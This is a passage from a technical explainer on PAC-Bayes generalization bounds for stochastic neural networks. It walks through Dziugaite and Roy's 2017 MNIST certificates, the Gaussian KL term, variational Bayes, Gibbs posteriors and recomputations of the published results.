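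To apply the theorem to the j-th prior, we replace δ with 6δ/(π²j²). The term ln(m/δ) then becomes

2 ln j + ln(π²m/(6δ)).

A gradient-based search cannot easily move along a discrete list, so Dziugaite and Roy let λ vary continuously during the search and substituted j = b ln(c/λ). The full problem is to minimise

> ĕ(N(w, s)) + √(B/2)

over w, s and λ, where

> B = [KL(N(w, s) ‖ N(w₀, λI)) + 2 ln(b ln(c/λ)) + ln(π²m/(6δ))] / (m − 1),

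with δ = 0.025, b = 100 and c = 0.1. The notation λI means that every weight has variance λ and is independent of the others.

Choosing λ during training loosens the bound only slightly. The search starts at λ = exp(−6), or about 0.0025, which corresponds to j ≈ 370. The union bound adds 2 ln 370 + ln(π²/6), or about 12 nats, compared with fixing the prior variance at this value in advance. After the search, λ has to be rounded to a value on the list, which changes it by at most about 0.5%. Near the best λ, this adds no more than about 3 nats for the 600-unit network. Both additions are very small when the KL divergence runs to thousands of nats.

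### The algorithm

The procedure is as follows:

1. Draw the initial weights w₀ and train the network by SGD until its training error is close to zero. The trained weights are the starting value of w.
2. Set each variance in s to the absolute value of the corresponding weight, and set λ to exp(−6).
3. Draw a vector ξ of independent standard Gaussian numbers, one per weight, and form the noisy weights w + ξ√s, multiplying entry by entry.
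4. Compute the logistic loss of the network with these weights on the training set, and add √(B/2).
5. Compute the gradient of this sum with respect to w, ½ ln s and ½ ln λ, and subtract a small multiple of it from these parameters. Go back to step 3 with new noise.

Using logarithms keeps the variances positive without an extra constraint. The paper's pseudocode contains two errors. It sets the parameters equal to the learning rate times the gradient, instead of subtracting that product from their current values. It also starts ½ ln s, rather than s, at the absolute value of the weight, which would make every variance at least 1. The paper's main text gives the starting values in step 2.

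Dziugaite and Roy ran this loop for 200,000 steps, with a learning rate of 0.001 for the first 150,000 and 0.0001 for the rest. They used the whole training set at each step and the RMSprop optimiser, which adapts the step size for each parameter to the recent size of its gradients. The centre of the prior stayed at w₀ throughout, but the means w could move away from the SGD solution, which made the bounds tighter.

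Step 3 makes the gradient easy to compute. Because the distribution of ξ does not depend on w or s, the gradient of the average loss equals the average of the gradients for individual draws of ξ, so one draw gives an unbiased estimate. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015) had already used this technique to train mean-field posteriors in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*. If ordinary backpropagation gives a gradient g for one noisy weight, the loss contributes g to the gradient for its mean and gξ√s to the gradient for ½ ln s, so a single backward pass is enough for both.

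The same gradients take over the role of Langford and Caruana's sensitivity search. Suppose that the loss has curvature h in the direction of one weight, so that noise of variance s raises the average loss by about hs/2. The part of the KL divergence that depends on this variance is (s/λ − ln s)/2. If the KL divergence has a weight of κ in the objective, the best variance satisfies

1/s = 1/λ + h/κ.

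A weight that has no effect on the loss gets the prior variance λ, so its noise adds nothing to the KL divergence. A weight with a large effect gets a variance of about κ/h, which is smaller the more its noise would raise the loss. Gradient descent measures the curvature while all the other weights are noisy too, which testing the weights one at a time cannot do.

The search starts far inside the range where only Pinsker's relaxation gives a usable gradient. If SGD has left most weights of the 600-unit network near their initial size, the KL divergence starts at about 2 million nats, which makes the budget B about 37 and √(B/2) about 4.3.

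After the search, Dziugaite and Roy rounded λ up or down to a value on the list, whichever gave the lower bound. They then computed the bound using the actual classification error instead of the logistic loss, and the inverse of the binary KL instead of Pinsker's inequality. They could not compute ê(Q) exactly, so they drew n = 150,000 networks from Q and averaged their training errors. With probability at least 1 − δ′, the binary KL divergence between this average and ê(Q) is at most ln(2/δ′)/n. For δ′ = 0.01, inverting this gives an upper limit on ê(Q) that is only 0.001 to 0.002 above the measured average. Putting this limit and the budget B into kl⁻¹ gives the certificate, which holds with probability at least 1 − 0.025 − 0.01 = 0.965 over the draw of the training set and the sampling of the networks. The logistic loss and Pinsker's inequality therefore affect which posterior the search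 finds, but they do not loosen its certificate.

### How does the objective differ from variational Bayes?

In Bayesian inference, the posterior is the prior multiplied by the likelihood, which is the probability that the model gives to the observed labels, and then normalised. Computing it exactly is infeasible for a large neural network. Variational Bayes looks for the member of a simpler family, such as mean-field Gaussians, with the smallest KL divergence from the Bayesian posterior. Let the log-loss of an example be minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to its correct label. From the definitions,

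KL(Q ‖ Bayesian posterior) = m × (average log-loss under Q) + KL(Q‖P) + ln(marginal likelihood).

The marginal likelihood is the likelihood averaged over the prior. It does not depend on Q, so we can leave it out of the minimisation. Dividing the rest by m gives the objective

average log-loss + KL(Q‖P)/m.

Blundell and colleagues minimised this objective, up to the factor 1/m. Hinton and van Camp's objective has the same form, with squared error in place of the log-loss.

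Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference*, explain why the two approaches have such similar objectives. They start from a PAC-Bayes bound by Catoni. For a fixed trade-off constant, this bound is lowest when the sum m × (average loss) + KL(Q‖P) is lowest. Among all distributions, the Gibbs posterior, which reweights the prior by exp(−m × loss), minimises this sum. When the loss is the log-loss, this factor is the likelihood, so the Gibbs posterior is the Bayesian posterior. The minimum of the sum is then minus the logarithm of the marginal likelihood, so a model with a higher marginal likelihood has a lower bound.

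Catoni's bound requires a bounded loss, which complicates this equivalence because the log-loss grows without limit as the probability of the correct label approaches zero. Germain and colleagues first exclude parameters for which this happens, then prove a bound for certain unbounded losses. The version of that bound that yields the Bayesian posterior contains a constant that does not shrink as the data set grows.

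The 2017 objective differs from the variational one mainly in having a square root around the KL term. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) identifies the same difference between the marginal likelihood and McAllester's original bound. To see how much the square root matters, we can differentiate it. If the KL divergence rises by one nat, √(B/2) rises by about

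1 / ((m − 1)√(8B)).

For a comparison with variational Bayes, the losses must also be in the same units. Dziugaite and Roy's logistic loss has a factor of 1/ln 2, so for two classes the log-loss is ln 2 times the logistic loss. If we multiply their whole objective by ln 2, then near any given solution it behaves like

average log-loss + η × KL(Q‖P)/m, with η = ln 2 / √(8B).

Variational Bayes has η = 1. The final KL divergence for the 600-unit network was 5,144 nats, which gives B ≈ 0.094 and η ≈ 0.80. At that point, the 2017 objective therefore penalises the KL divergence slightly less than variational Bayes does, which is equivalent to counting each training example 1.25 times in variational Bayes. For the largest network, whose KL divergence was 8,558 nats, η is about 0.62. Without the factor of 1/ln 2 in the loss, η would be about 1.15 for the 600-unit network, and the objective would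 penalise the KL divergence more than variational Bayes does.

At the start of the search, where B is about 37, η is about 0.04. It rises as the KL divergence falls, much like the factor that Hinton and van Camp increased by hand from 0.05 to 1. Blundell and colleagues instead put most of the KL penalty on the first few batches of each pass through the data, while keeping its total weight at 1. In the 2017 objective, η follows from the bound, whereas Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues describe it in variational training as a heuristic setting tuned on validation data.

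But the automatic schedule does not seem to have been essential. Dziugaite and Roy also tried an objective without the square root, the logistic loss plus (KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ))/(m − 1), and found no difference in the results. This is plausible because η is then fixed at ln 2 (0.69), close to the values the original objective reached by the end. Their search also began from a trained network, so it was less likely to get stuck at a useless solution like the one in the peptide experiment.

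The two methods also treat the prior differently. Blundell and colleagues found that adjusting the prior during training made their results worse. A prior has few parameters, so it adapts quickly to the poor weights at the beginning of training and then makes it harder for the posterior to move away from them. Dziugaite and Roy adjusted λ throughout their search, but they probably avoided this problem too because they started from trained weights. Their union bound also adds a penalty for adjusting λ, which variational training usually omits.

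A posterior found by variational Bayes can receive a PAC-Bayes certificate if its prior meets the theorem's conditions, but the value of the variational objective is not itself an upper bound on the true error. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues point out that PAC-Bayes training generally has no "true posterior" to approximate, which leaves more freedom in choosing the loss and the distributions.

Both approaches depend on how well the chosen family of distributions can describe a good network in few bits, and there is evidence that the usual variational methods do this badly. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, measured how well neural networks compress their training labels when the bits needed for the parameters are also counted. Variational methods compressed surprisingly poorly, even though they are trained to minimise this total length. Simple methods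 that encode the data incrementally did far better. A large KL divergence after optimisation may therefore be due as much to the Gaussian family and the search as to the information the network needs for its task.

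## How is the KL term computed, and what if it has no formula?

Dziugaite and Roy computed the KL divergence exactly, even though training a stochastic neural network involves drawing random weights at every step. Their prior and posterior are both Gaussian, and the KL divergence between two Gaussians has a formula that needs only the means and variances. They did have to estimate the posterior's training error by sampling, with a small correction, and Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues did the same. Some Bayesian methods also estimate the KL term by sampling. Blundell and colleagues, for example, preferred a prior that mixes two Gaussians, for which there is no exact formula.

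### The Gaussian formula

Take a single weight with prior mean w₀ and variance λ, and posterior mean w and variance s. The KL divergence is the average, over draws x from the posterior, of

ln(q(x)/p(x)) = ½ ln(λ/s) − (x − w)²/(2s) + (x − w₀)²/(2λ),

where q and p are the densities of the posterior and the prior. The average of (x − w)² is s, and the average of (x − w₀)² is s + (w − w₀)². Substituting these gives

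KL for one weight = ½ [s/λ − 1 − ln(s/λ) + (w − w₀)²/λ].

The weights are independent under both distributions, so the divergence for a network with d weights is the sum over all of them:

> KL(Q‖P) = ½ [‖s‖₁/λ − d + ‖w − w₀‖²/λ + d ln λ − Σ ln sᵢ].

Here ‖s‖₁ is the sum of the posterior variances, and ‖w − w₀‖² is the squared distance between the posterior and prior means. The distance term measures how far training has moved the weights. The other four terms compare the noise in the posterior with the noise in the prior. They add up to zero when every posterior variance equals λ, and to a positive number otherwise. As any variance sᵢ approaches zero, −ln sᵢ grows without limit, so a posterior concentrated on one setting of the weights has infinite divergence.

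For a given posterior, we can find the best prior variance by setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero:

λ = (‖s‖₁ + ‖w − w₀‖²)/d.

This λ is the average squared distance of a weight from its starting value when we draw the weights from the posterior. At this λ, the variance and distance terms add up to d and cancel the −d, so the divergence is half the sum of ln(λ/sᵢ). With hundreds of thousands of weights, the small penalty for choosing λ in Dziugaite and Roy's objective hardly changes the best λ.

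### What a single weight adds

The search starts at λ = e⁻⁶, which is a standard deviation of about 0.05. With that prior, one weight adds the following amounts to the divergence:

| Distance of the mean from w₀ | Posterior standard deviation | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 50 |
| 0 | 0.005 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 0.0005 | 4.1 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

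Making a weight's standard deviation ten times smaller adds about 2 nats to the KL divergence, while moving its mean ten times further from the prior mean multiplies the movement's contribution by 100. Large movements therefore increase the divergence much more than high precision does. The divergence also increases when a weight has more noise than it has under the prior, so making the unimportant weights as noisy as possible does not reduce it.

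The divergence therefore depends on how far the weights have moved and how precise they need to be, not directly on how many there are. The 600-unit network's divergence of 5,144 nats averages 0.011 nats for each of its 471,000 weights. With λ = e⁻⁶, the same total would allow about 2,850 weights to have a standard deviation of 0.005 if all the others kept their prior distribution. Doubling the hidden layer to 1,200 units doubled the number of weights but raised the divergence by only 16%. A network with two layers of 300 units had fewer weights than the 600-unit network (326,000) but a higher divergence (5,791 nats).

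The number of weights still matters if all of them have to change a little. If each of the 471,000 weights added 0.1 nats to the KL term, the total would be 47,100 nats, and the bound would be at least 0.57 even with no training errors. A good certificate therefore requires the great majority of weights to stay very close to the prior.

### Different weights, same function

The PAC-Bayes theorem is about classifiers, and many settings of the weights can produce the same classifier. The KL divergence can therefore be smaller over functions than over weights. For example, a one-weight network that predicts the sign of wx can compute only two functions of x, because only the sign of w matters. Suppose the prior for w has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the posterior has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. The Gaussian formula gives a divergence of 0.82 nats over weights. The prior gives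 each function a probability of 50%, and the posterior gives them 97.7% and 2.3%, so the divergence over functions is only 0.58 nats. For a posterior with mean 10 and standard deviation 0.01, the divergence is 54 nats over weights but only 0.69 nats over functions.

*Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) proves that the divergence over functions never exceeds the divergence over weights. The PAC-Bayes bound is valid with either, so the function-space divergence would give a certificate at least as good if it could be computed.

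Dziugaite and Roy considered one source of this gap, the symmetries of the network. If we reorder the hidden units, together with the weights attached to them, the network computes the same function. A layer of 600 units has 600! possible orders, and each corresponds to a different point in weight space. If we draw weights from Q and then shuffle the hidden units at random, the distribution over functions and the training error stay the same, but the distribution over weights now consists of 600! copies of Q. If the copies do not overlap, the density on each one is Q's density divided by 600!. A prior that treats all hidden units alike, such as a Gaussian centred at zero, has the same density on every copy, so the divergence falls by ln 600!, or about 3,240 nats. Reordering cannot reduce it further, because the reduction is smaller when copies overlap. With 55,000 images, a reduction of 3,240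 nats would lower the budget by 0.059.

Computing this saving seems intractable. The density of the shuffled distribution is an average over 600! Gaussians, and 600! has 1,409 digits. Using only some of the orders hardly helps because the saving grows at most logarithmically with the number of orders, so a million orders would save at most 14 nats. A valid certificate could also use a lower bound on the saving, but Dziugaite and Roy found it hard to derive a useful one.

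Dziugaite and Roy centred the prior at the initial weights w₀. Random initialisation makes the hidden units differ. If SGD mostly preserves these differences, the trained weights will be closer to w₀ than a reordered copy of them would be, so the prior can favour the trained weights over that copy. We cannot subtract another 3,240 nats from the reported KL of 5,144 nats, because that figure already comes from a prior that distinguishes between the hidden units.

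Centring the prior at the random starting weights w₀ probably helps more by removing their entire contribution to the KL term than by dealing with symmetry. With a prior centred at zero and λ = e⁻⁶, the starting value of each weight adds about 0.25 nats on average, before any training. For the 600-unit network this comes to about 118,000 nats, which alone would raise the bound to 0.88. Reordering the units could save at most 3,240 nats. The optimiser could reduce the total by shrinking the weights or adding noise, but this would probably increase the training error.

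### The cost of treating weights as independent

A mean-field posterior can make the KL term large when weights depend on each other. Suppose a network's output depends on 1,000 weights only through their sum, and the standard deviation of this sum must be a tenth of its value under the prior. A Gaussian with correlated weights can reduce the noise in the sum and leave the other 999 directions in weight space unchanged, which adds about 1.8 nats to the KL term. If the weights are independent, the variance of the sum is the sum of their variances, so the standard deviation of every weight has to fall to about a tenth of its prior value, which adds about 1,800 nats. In practice, the optimiser would probably reach a solution with a noisier sum and a higher training error.

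The KL divergence also has an exact formula when the posterior is a Gaussian with correlated weights. If Σ is the posterior's covariance matrix, we replace ‖s‖₁ in the formula with the sum of Σ's diagonal entries, and the sum of the ln sᵢ with the logarithm of Σ's determinant. This is hard to use for large networks because Σ would have about 222 billion entries for the 600-unit network.

In *Dissecting Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds based on the Mean-Field Approximation*, Pitas (2019) tested which parts of the 2017 method made it succeed, using MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 300 units. Pitas started with a prior centred at zero and a posterior with the same variance for every weight, then moved the centre of the prior to the initial weights, and finally learned a separate variance for each weight. Moving the centre made the bounds nonvacuous. Learning the variances improved them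 little, if at all.

Pitas kept the posterior means fixed at the trained weights and did not test the gain from adjusting them, so the result does not show that the whole 2017 optimisation was unnecessary.

The poor results from learning the variances could be due to the search or to the mean-field family itself. To separate the two, Pitas used the fact that the loss is roughly quadratic near the trained weights. The best covariance matrix then has a formula,

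Σ⁻¹ = I/λ + H/κ,

where I is the identity matrix, H is the matrix of the loss's curvatures and κ is the weight of the KL term in the objective. This extends the earlier rule for the variance of a single weight. Using only the diagonal of H, which keeps the weights independent, Pitas obtained MNIST bounds 5–10% better than those from the search, so the search was partly to blame. Fitting the prior variances to the training data as well gave another 5–10%. The theorem does not allow this, but it gives an idea of the best that a mean-field posterior could achieve with those means. Even these bounds were far from tight, and on CIFAR10 all of them were vacuous.

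Pitas then allowed correlations between the weights leading into the same unit. All the units in a layer receive the same inputs, so the approximation needs only one curvature matrix per layer. At low to medium training errors, the resulting bounds were better than even the invalid mean-field ones, by 8.2%, 7.5% and 4.4% on versions of MNIST with ten, five and two classes. The mean-field restriction therefore loosens the bounds, and allowing these correlations partly reverses this while keeping the KL divergence exact.

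### Posteriors without a formula

More flexible posteriors, such as normalising flows, usually have no formula for the KL divergence. A normalising flow turns Gaussian noise into weights through a series of invertible functions. We can draw weights w from it and compute the density q(w) of each draw. The KL divergence is defined as the mean of ln(q(w)/p(w)) under q, so the average over the draws is an unbiased estimate of it. Unbiased estimates are good enough for training, because gradient descent already works with noisy gradients.

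A certificate requires an upper limit on the KL divergence, so an unbiased estimate isn't enough, because the average over the draws may be too low. Suppose the log-ratio is 500 for 99.9% of draws and 1,000,000 for the rest. The KL divergence is then about 1,500 nats, but 100 draws have a 90% chance of missing the rare value and giving an estimate of exactly 500. The training error doesn't have this problem because it always lies between 0 and 1, which limits how much a few unseen networks can change the average. The log-ratio has no general upper limit. One could assume a limit on its variance or its largest value, but the certificate would then depend on that assumption.

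The Gibbs posterior is harder still, because even its density is unknown. It has the form

q(w) = p(w) exp(−m L(w)) / Z,

where L(w) is the average training loss and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking the logarithm of q(w)/p(w) and averaging over the posterior gives

KL(Q‖P) = −ln Z − m × (average of L under Q).

We can estimate the average loss by sampling, but Z is harder to estimate because it is the average of exp(−m L(w)) over the prior. Nearly all networks drawn from the prior have a high loss, while most of Z may come from extremely rare networks with a low loss. A simple average over sampled networks would therefore almost certainly give a value of Z that is far too small.

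### Thermodynamic integration

Ujváry, Flamich and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating optimal PAC-Bayes bounds with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, estimated Z with a method from physics called thermodynamic integration, which moves from the prior to the posterior in small steps. For each β between 0 and 1, let π_β be the distribution proportional to p(w) exp(−β m L(w)). It is the prior at β = 0 and the Gibbs posterior at β = 1. If Z_β is its normalising constant, the derivative of −ln Z_β with respect to β is the average of m L(w) under π_β. Since Z₀ = 1, integrating this derivative gives

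> −ln Z = ∫₀¹ (average of m L(w) under π_β) dβ.

Each value on the right-hand side is an average loss, which Ujváry and colleagues estimated by drawing samples from π_β with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. They ran four chains of 5,000 samples for each β. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats the weights as the position of a ball on a landscape where more probable weights lie lower. It gives the ball a random push, follows its motion for a while, and then accepts or rejects the new position by a rule that makes the visited positions follow π_β in the long run. The method requires the density only up to a constant factor.

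They still had to replace the integral with a finite sum. The average loss falls as β rises, so using the value at the left end of each interval always overestimates −ln Z, which is the safe direction for a certificate. They instead used the more accurate trapezium rule, which joins neighbouring values with straight lines. They argued that this is also safe because the curve is convex, but their proof applies an inequality in the wrong direction, and the curve is not always convex. Suppose that m L is 0 for one of 1,000 equally likely classifiers and 5 for the others. The exact value of −ln Z is 4.862. With four intervals, the left-end rule gives 4.928, but the trapezium rule gives 4.848, which is below the exact value.

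### How much tighter are the bounds for the Gibbs posterior?

Ujváry and colleagues compared Gibbs posteriors with mean-field posteriors for the same networks and priors on 60,000 MNIST images. They used a network with 15,742 weights to tell even digits from odd ones, and one with 118,282 weights to tell all ten digits apart.

| Task | Posterior | Training error | Test error | KL divergence (nats) | Certificate |
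|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary MNIST | Mean-field | 0.096 | 0.093 | 630 | 0.164 |
| Binary MNIST | Gibbs | 0.040 | 0.042 | 1,170 | 0.108 |
| Full MNIST | Mean-field | 0.124 | 0.120 | 1,180 | 0.207 |
| Full MNIST | Gibbs | 0.065 | 0.069 | 2,000 | 0.176 |

The Gibbs posteriors had the larger KL divergences, but their training errors were so much lower that the certificates still improved. On the binary task, the Gibbs certificate also fell from 0.134 to 0.108 when the number of images rose from 30,000 to 60,000, while the mean-field certificate stayed at about 0.16.

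The Gibbs certificates are estimates that rest on several assumptions. The correction for sampling requires independent draws, but successive samples in a chain are correlated. After discarding the start of each chain, Ujváry and colleagues kept only 1,000 to 3,000 of the remaining 19,800 samples. This thinning makes the samples roughly uncorrelated but not necessarily independent. The chains must also have reached the distributions they are meant to sample. The standard checks suggested that they had, but no check can prove it. On full MNIST, some chains accepted fewer than 40% of their proposed moves, while the ideal is about 65%.

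Ujváry and colleagues also computed a cruder bound as a safeguard, replacing the estimated KL divergence with a limit calculated from the mean-field posterior. This bound assumes only that the samples are not much further from the true Gibbs posterior than the mean-field posterior is. It gave 0.118 for binary MNIST and 0.188 for full MNIST, still better than the mean-field certificates.

The true advantage of the Gibbs posterior may be larger than the table shows. In theory, it minimises a linear PAC-Bayes bound on the smooth loss used for sampling, so no mean-field posterior should do better on that bound, yet in three of the six settings the mean-field posterior appeared to. Ujváry and colleagues suspect that they considerably overestimated the KL divergence of the Gibbs posterior. However, Pitas's results suggest that some of the gap may come from imperfect training of the mean-field posterior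 rather than from the restriction to independent weights. There is good evidence that mean-field posteriors loosen the bound, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and the networks were small.

### Estimating the divergence over functions

Valle-Pérez and Louis used distributions over functions instead of weights. Let P(S) be the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights classifies every example in the training set S correctly. This is the *marginal likelihood* of the training labels when the model allows no errors. The posterior is the prior restricted to functions that fit all the labels. Each of these functions has posterior probability equal to its prior probability divided by P(S), so the log-ratio of posterior to prior is always ln(1/P(S)), which is therefore also the KL divergence.

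Among posteriors with zero training error, the prior restricted to the region of weight space where that error is zero has the smallest divergence from the original prior. It covers the whole region, including every reordering of the hidden units, whereas a Gaussian around one trained network covers only a small part. Valle-Pérez and Louis suggest that this is one of the main reasons their bound is much tighter than bounds based on weights.

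Their theorem applies to a single function drawn from this posterior. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training set and at least 1 − γ over the draw of the function, its true error ε satisfies

> −ln(1 − ε) < [ln(1/P(S)) + ln m + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ)] / (m − 1).

If 10,000 examples have ln(1/P(S)) = 1,000, and δ and γ are both 0.05, the true error is below 0.097. The theorem assumes noise-free labels, so zero true error is possible in principle.

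P(S) is hard to compute. In this example it would be e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is too small to estimate by drawing random networks and counting how many fit the labels. Valle-Pérez and Louis therefore replaced the network with a *Gaussian process*, which describes its outputs in the limit of infinitely wide layers. A random network's outputs on the m training inputs then follow a joint Gaussian distribution, so for two classes P(S) is the probability that all m outputs have the correct signs. They estimated the covariances of the outputs from randomly initialised networks and approximated the probability of the signs with an algorithm called expectation propagation. The computing time grows with the cube of m, which limits the method to about 100,000 examples.

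The theorem is rigorous, but neither approximation comes with an error guarantee, so the result is an estimate of a bound and not a certificate. The theorem also requires the function to be a random draw from the posterior, whereas practitioners train networks with SGD or similar methods. Valle-Pérez and Louis cite experiments in which SGD finds functions with roughly the probabilities the posterior gives them, and their estimates follow several trends in test error. But as *Position* (2025) points out, the estimate depends only on the architecture's prior over functions and the data, not on the path that training takes through weight space. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) describes training a network on an additional "attack set" of wrongly labelled examples. The network can still fit the original training set while making more errors on new data. The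 estimated bound doesn't change, because the original training set, and therefore P(S), is the same.

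## What did the 2017 experiment find, and why did the bound come out below one?

Dziugaite and Roy obtained error bounds between 0.161 and 0.223 for six stochastic networks that separate the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. The networks' measured error on test images was about 0.034, so the bounds were roughly five to six times the measured error. They were still far below 0.5, the error rate of random guessing.

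The training set had 55,000 images and the test set 10,000. All the networks were fully connected, with one to three hidden layers of 300 to 1,200 ReLU units. The starting weights came from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.04, cut off at two standard deviations. The first stage was ordinary training by SGD with momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one. It took 20 passes through the data in batches of 100, or 11,000 steps.

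In the second stage, the search for a posterior took 200,000 steps. Each step used the whole training set, so this stage made 10,000 times as many passes through the data as SGD had.

Dziugaite and Roy also trained one 600-unit network on labels chosen by coin toss. SGD needed 120 passes to bring its training error close to zero. For this network, they began the second stage with less noise in the weights, used the smaller learning rate throughout and ran 500,000 steps.

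### The results

"SGD" refers to the ordinary network after the first stage, and "stochastic" to the network with random weights after the second. The last column lists the best known upper limit on the VC dimension, in millions.

| Hidden layers | Weights | SGD training error | SGD test error | Stochastic training error | Stochastic test error | KL divergence (nats) | Certificate | VC limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
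| 600 | 471,601 | 0.001 | 0.018 | 0.028 | 0.034 | 5,144 | 0.161 | 26 |
| 1,200 | 943,201 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.027 | 0.035 | 5,977 | 0.179 | 56 |
| 300, 300 | 326,101 | 0.000 | 0.015 | 0.027 | 0.034 | 5,791 | 0.170 | 26 |
| 600, 600 | 832,201 | 0.000 | 0.016 | 0.028 | 0.033 | 6,534 | 0.186 | 66 |
| 1,200, 1,200 | 2,384,401 | 0.000 | 0.015 | 0.029 | 0.035 | 8,558 | 0.223 | 187 |
| 600, 600, 600 | 1,192,801 | 0.000 | 0.013 | 0.027 | 0.032 | 7,861 | 0.201 | 121 |
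| 600, random labels | 471,601 | 0.007 | 0.508 | 0.112 | 0.503 | 201,131 | 1.352 | 26 |

The largest network has 7.3 times as many weights as the smallest, but its KL divergence is only 48% higher. The VC limits grow about as fast as the number of weights, and even the smallest limit is more than 400 times the number of training images.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *Dissecting Hessian* with slightly different settings and obtained certificates of 0.154, 0.175, 0.169 and 0.192 for the first four networks in the table. The results therefore do not depend on one lucky run or one group's code. They also ran the method on all ten digits, where guessing is wrong 90% of the time. The certificate for a 600-unit network rose to 0.287, although the ordinary network's test error was only 0.018. Merging the digits into two classes therefore made the 2017 certificates considerably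 lower, but the method also works without merging them.

### Rebuilding a certificate

The certificate for the 600-unit network can be recomputed by hand. The KL divergence is 5,144 nats, and the budget B has two further terms. The choice of prior variance adds 2 ln j, where j is the position of the chosen variance on the list. At the starting value λ = e⁻⁶ this is 11.8 nats. The confidence term is

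ln(π²m/(6δ)) = ln(π² × 55,000/0.15) = 15.1 nats.

The paper does not give the final λ, but j enters only through its logarithm. Any λ between 0.0001 and 0.05 gives a total between 23 and 29 nats for the two terms. With 27 nats, the budget is

B = (5,144 + 27)/54,999 = 0.0940.

The certificate is the largest true error whose binary KL divergence from the training error of 0.028 stays within this budget. At 0.161,

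kl(0.028 ‖ 0.161) = 0.028 ln(0.028/0.161) + 0.972 ln(0.972/0.839) = −0.0490 + 0.1430 = 0.0940,

so the certificate is 0.161, as published. Pinsker's relaxation would have given 0.028 + √(0.0940/2) = 0.245. Inverting the binary KL after the search therefore lowered the certificate by about a third, without any change to the network.

The same calculation reproduces the certificates of three other networks to within about 0.001. From the published KL divergences of the remaining two, it gives 0.174 instead of the table's 0.179 for the network with 1,200 hidden units, and 0.206 instead of 0.201 for the one with three hidden layers. These differences are too small to affect any conclusion but too large to be rounding errors, so the table probably contains a misprint or numbers from different runs.

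The bound is far from tight. The stochastic network's error was only 0.006 higher on test images than on training images, while the bound allows a difference of 0.133. To certify a true error of 0.034 at the same training error, the bound's complexity term would have to be 0.00058, which corresponds to a total of 32 nats. The prior variance and confidence terms account for 27 of these, so the KL divergence could be at most 5 nats. No posterior that classifies digits well could be that close to a prior centred on random weights.

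### Sampled networks and the confidence of 0.965

The training error of 0.028 is itself an upper limit, because it includes the correction for estimating the average from 150,000 sampled networks. With δ′ = 0.01, this correction allows a binary KL divergence of

ln(2/0.01)/150,000 = 0.0000353.

The correction for sampling turns an average training error of about 0.0266 into a limit of 0.028, which raises the certificate by about 0.003 from 0.158. With 1,000 sampled networks and the same average, the limit would have been 0.047 and the certificate 0.194. This part of the looseness can be made as small as one likes by sampling more networks, which requires more computing but no more labelled images.

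Each certificate holds with probability at least 1 − 0.025 − 0.01 = 0.965, after allowing 0.025 for a failure of the PAC-Bayes bound and 0.01 for a failure of the sampling. The probability that all six hold is guaranteed only to be at least 1 − 6 × 0.035 = 0.79. Dividing both failure probabilities by six would restore 0.965 for the whole set. This would add ln 6, or 1.8 nats, to each budget and slightly raise the sampling limit, but each certificate would rise by less than 0.001. Requiring high confidence raises this kind of bound very little, and nearly all of the certificate comes from the training error and the KL divergence.

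### The random-label figure

For the network trained on random labels, the budget is (201,131 + 27)/54,999 = 3.657. The published figure, 1.352, is the square root of half this budget. It is therefore only the second term of Pinsker's bound and omits the training error of 0.112, so it is not comparable with the other certificates. Dziugaite and Roy printed it because their procedure returns 1 whenever Pinsker's bound reaches 1. Exact inversion gives 0.989, which is below 1 but equally useless.

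A bound on this network had to be poor. When labels are coin tosses, every classifier has a true error of exactly 0.5, so a valid certificate cannot be lower. The theorem therefore also sets a minimum for the KL divergence. A posterior with a training error of 0.112 must satisfy

KL(Q‖P) ≥ 54,999 × kl(0.112 ‖ 0.5) − 27 ≈ 18,800 nats,

except on the rare samples for which the bound fails. The actual divergence was more than ten times this minimum.

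The best strategy on random labels is not to learn them. A posterior equal to the prior has a KL divergence of 0 and a training error of about 0.5, which gives a certificate of 0.516. Dziugaite and Roy remark that the training error should ideally have risen to nearly 50% while the KL term fell to near zero. Their search did not get that far, and its objective ended above 1.352. Leaving the weights at the prior would have given a value only slightly above 1, because an untrained network's scores are close to zero, which makes its logistic loss close to 1. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, they reached a certificate of 0.605 on random labels. The exact value of 1.352 is therefore due more to the search than to the network, but no search could have produced a valid certificate below 0.5.

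### How small did the KL divergence have to be?

At a training error of zero, the certificate is 1 − exp(−B), which is below 0.5 only if B is less than ln 2. With 55,000 images, this requires a KL divergence below about 38,000 nats. At the actual training error of 0.028, the limit is about 31,000 nats. All six networks trained on true labels had KL divergences far below both limits.

By the same argument as above, 38,000 nats is also the least that a posterior needs to fit 55,000 random labels perfectly, since each label carries ln 2 nats of information. The certificate beats guessing when the posterior has moved less far from the prior than memorising the labels would require. The 600-unit network used 0.094 nats per image, about a seventh of the ln 2 nats needed to memorise a random label.

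The KL divergence averages only 0.011 nats per weight for the 600-unit network and 0.004 for the largest. At 0.011 nats, if a weight's mean stays at its starting value, its standard deviation can be only about 10% smaller than under the prior. If the standard deviation stays the same, the mean can move by 0.15 prior standard deviations. The average weight's distribution therefore stays almost as wide as the prior and centered very close to the starting value, which is why hundreds of thousands of weights do not make the bound vacuous. On random labels the average was 0.43 nats, enough to reduce a weight's standard deviation by more than half if its mean stays fixed.

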